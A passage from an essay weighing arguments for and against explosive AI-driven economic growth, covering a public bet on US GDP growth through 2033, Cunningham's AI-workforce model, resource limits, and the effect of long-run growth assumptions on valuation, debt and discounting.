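A list of necessary conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 33%. But they are connected, because AI that could solve most research problems would also help firms automate faster and defend themselves against cyberattacks. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point about their own list of objections. The general case against very fast growth therefore depends less on the number of conditions than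 on the difficulty of the hardest one, which is probably economy-wide automation within 15 years.

History gives some support to each side. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best year, so factories and infrastructure can expand that fast. But China was catching up with richer countries and could copy technologies they had already developed. No economy at the technological frontier has sustained 10% growth.

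### The bet

Moll has put money on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter through 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession does not count.

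At these odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and the others that it is higher. These inferences are uncertain because an extra dollar might be worth less to the winners in a much richer world, and the terms adjust the payments for inflation but not for this. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the disagreement as genuine and sides with Moll.

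The bet doesn't test everything Moll and Imas claim. If growth reached 12% in 2032 and went no higher, Moll would win the bet even though their article was wrong. Growth of 20% in 2036 would also come too late to count. If MacAskill's side won, we would know that AI can bring explosive growth for a year, but not how long it could last.

### The case for faster growth

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham responds to economists, including Imas, who seem to expect modest growth even if machines can do everything people can. He imagines 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a human, with their number doubling every year. If they all worked in the United States, its effective workforce would soon be roughly doubling every year too.

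In the draft essay, output grows by a third a year as a result. That is too low for the essay's production function, in which labour receives two-thirds of income. With capital and technology unchanged, doubling labour would multiply output by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59%. As firms built more equipment for the new workers, growth would move closer to 100%.

Slow adoption might not prevent this. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, so that half the gap would take 20 years to close. But potential output is doubling every year, so after five years it is 32 times its original level. Closing 3.5% of a gap that large in one year would add more than the economy's original output. He also argues that regulation would have to keep getting stricter to hold growth down, because the profits from avoiding it would keep rising.

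This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts full automation yet expects growth to stay near 3%, but a weaker one to Moll and Imas, who doubt that economy-wide automation will come within 15 years. The argument also depends mostly on the assumption that the number of AI workers doubles every year. Cunningham treats this as a conservative extrapolation of trends in AI chips, but his definition of AI includes robots that can do any physical task, so robots would have to multiply as fast as chips. He accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

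### Using a distant limit against a near-term forecast

Exponential growth cannot continue forever on a finite planet, as critics of AI growth forecasts sometimes argue, but this does not rule out growth of 10% a year in the 2030s. A ceiling would stop 10% growth within 15 years only if it were less than 4.2 times today's output. Limits on waste heat allow energy use alone to rise 600-fold or more.

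The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes a more serious argument from the historian Ian Morris. Growth of 3.5% a year for another century would make the economy about 30 times larger, and Morris says there are not enough of the resources people now use to produce that much. At 10% growth, the economy would reach that size in 36 years, so the practical limit he describes could matter within a lifetime. But Morris concludes only that the economy would have to change profoundly, and a shortage that appears when output is 30 times larger would not prevent output from first growing fourfold.

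### Extending a near-term rate over centuries

The opposite error is to take a growth rate that might be realistic for a decade or two and use it for centuries. Formulas for valuing companies, debts and distant benefits can imply 10% growth for 500 years, a forecast few people would make explicitly.

**Valuation.** Investors often estimate the value of a share whose payouts grow at a constant rate g for ever with the formula

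**value = next year's payout / (r − g),**

where r is the return they require. With a payout of $1, a required return of 12% and growth of 10%, the share is worth $50. About $13 of that comes from payouts more than 73 years away, by which time an economy growing that fast could have overheated the planet. If payouts instead grow by 10% for 20 years and by 3% after that, the share is worth only $22. At g = r the formula gives an infinite value.

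A company can grow faster than the economy only for a while. If a company's profits were 1% of world output and grew by 10% a year while the economy grew by 3%, they would equal the whole of world output after 70 years.

**Debt.** Suppose a government's debt equals one year's GDP. It pays 5% interest, borrows to cover that interest and otherwise balances its budget. If GDP grows 10% a year, the debt halves relative to GDP in 15 years without the government repaying any of it. If growth then falls to 2%, the ratio climbs back to its starting level in another 24 years. A plan that relied on permanent 10% growth would fail even if the forecast for the first 15 years was right. Fast growth would probably also raise interest rates, which would make the initial fall in the ratio smaller.

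**Discounting.** A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about half a cent today if investments return 10% every year. If they return the same 10% for the first 30 years but only 2% for the other 170, it is worth about $2,000, nearly 400,000 times as much.
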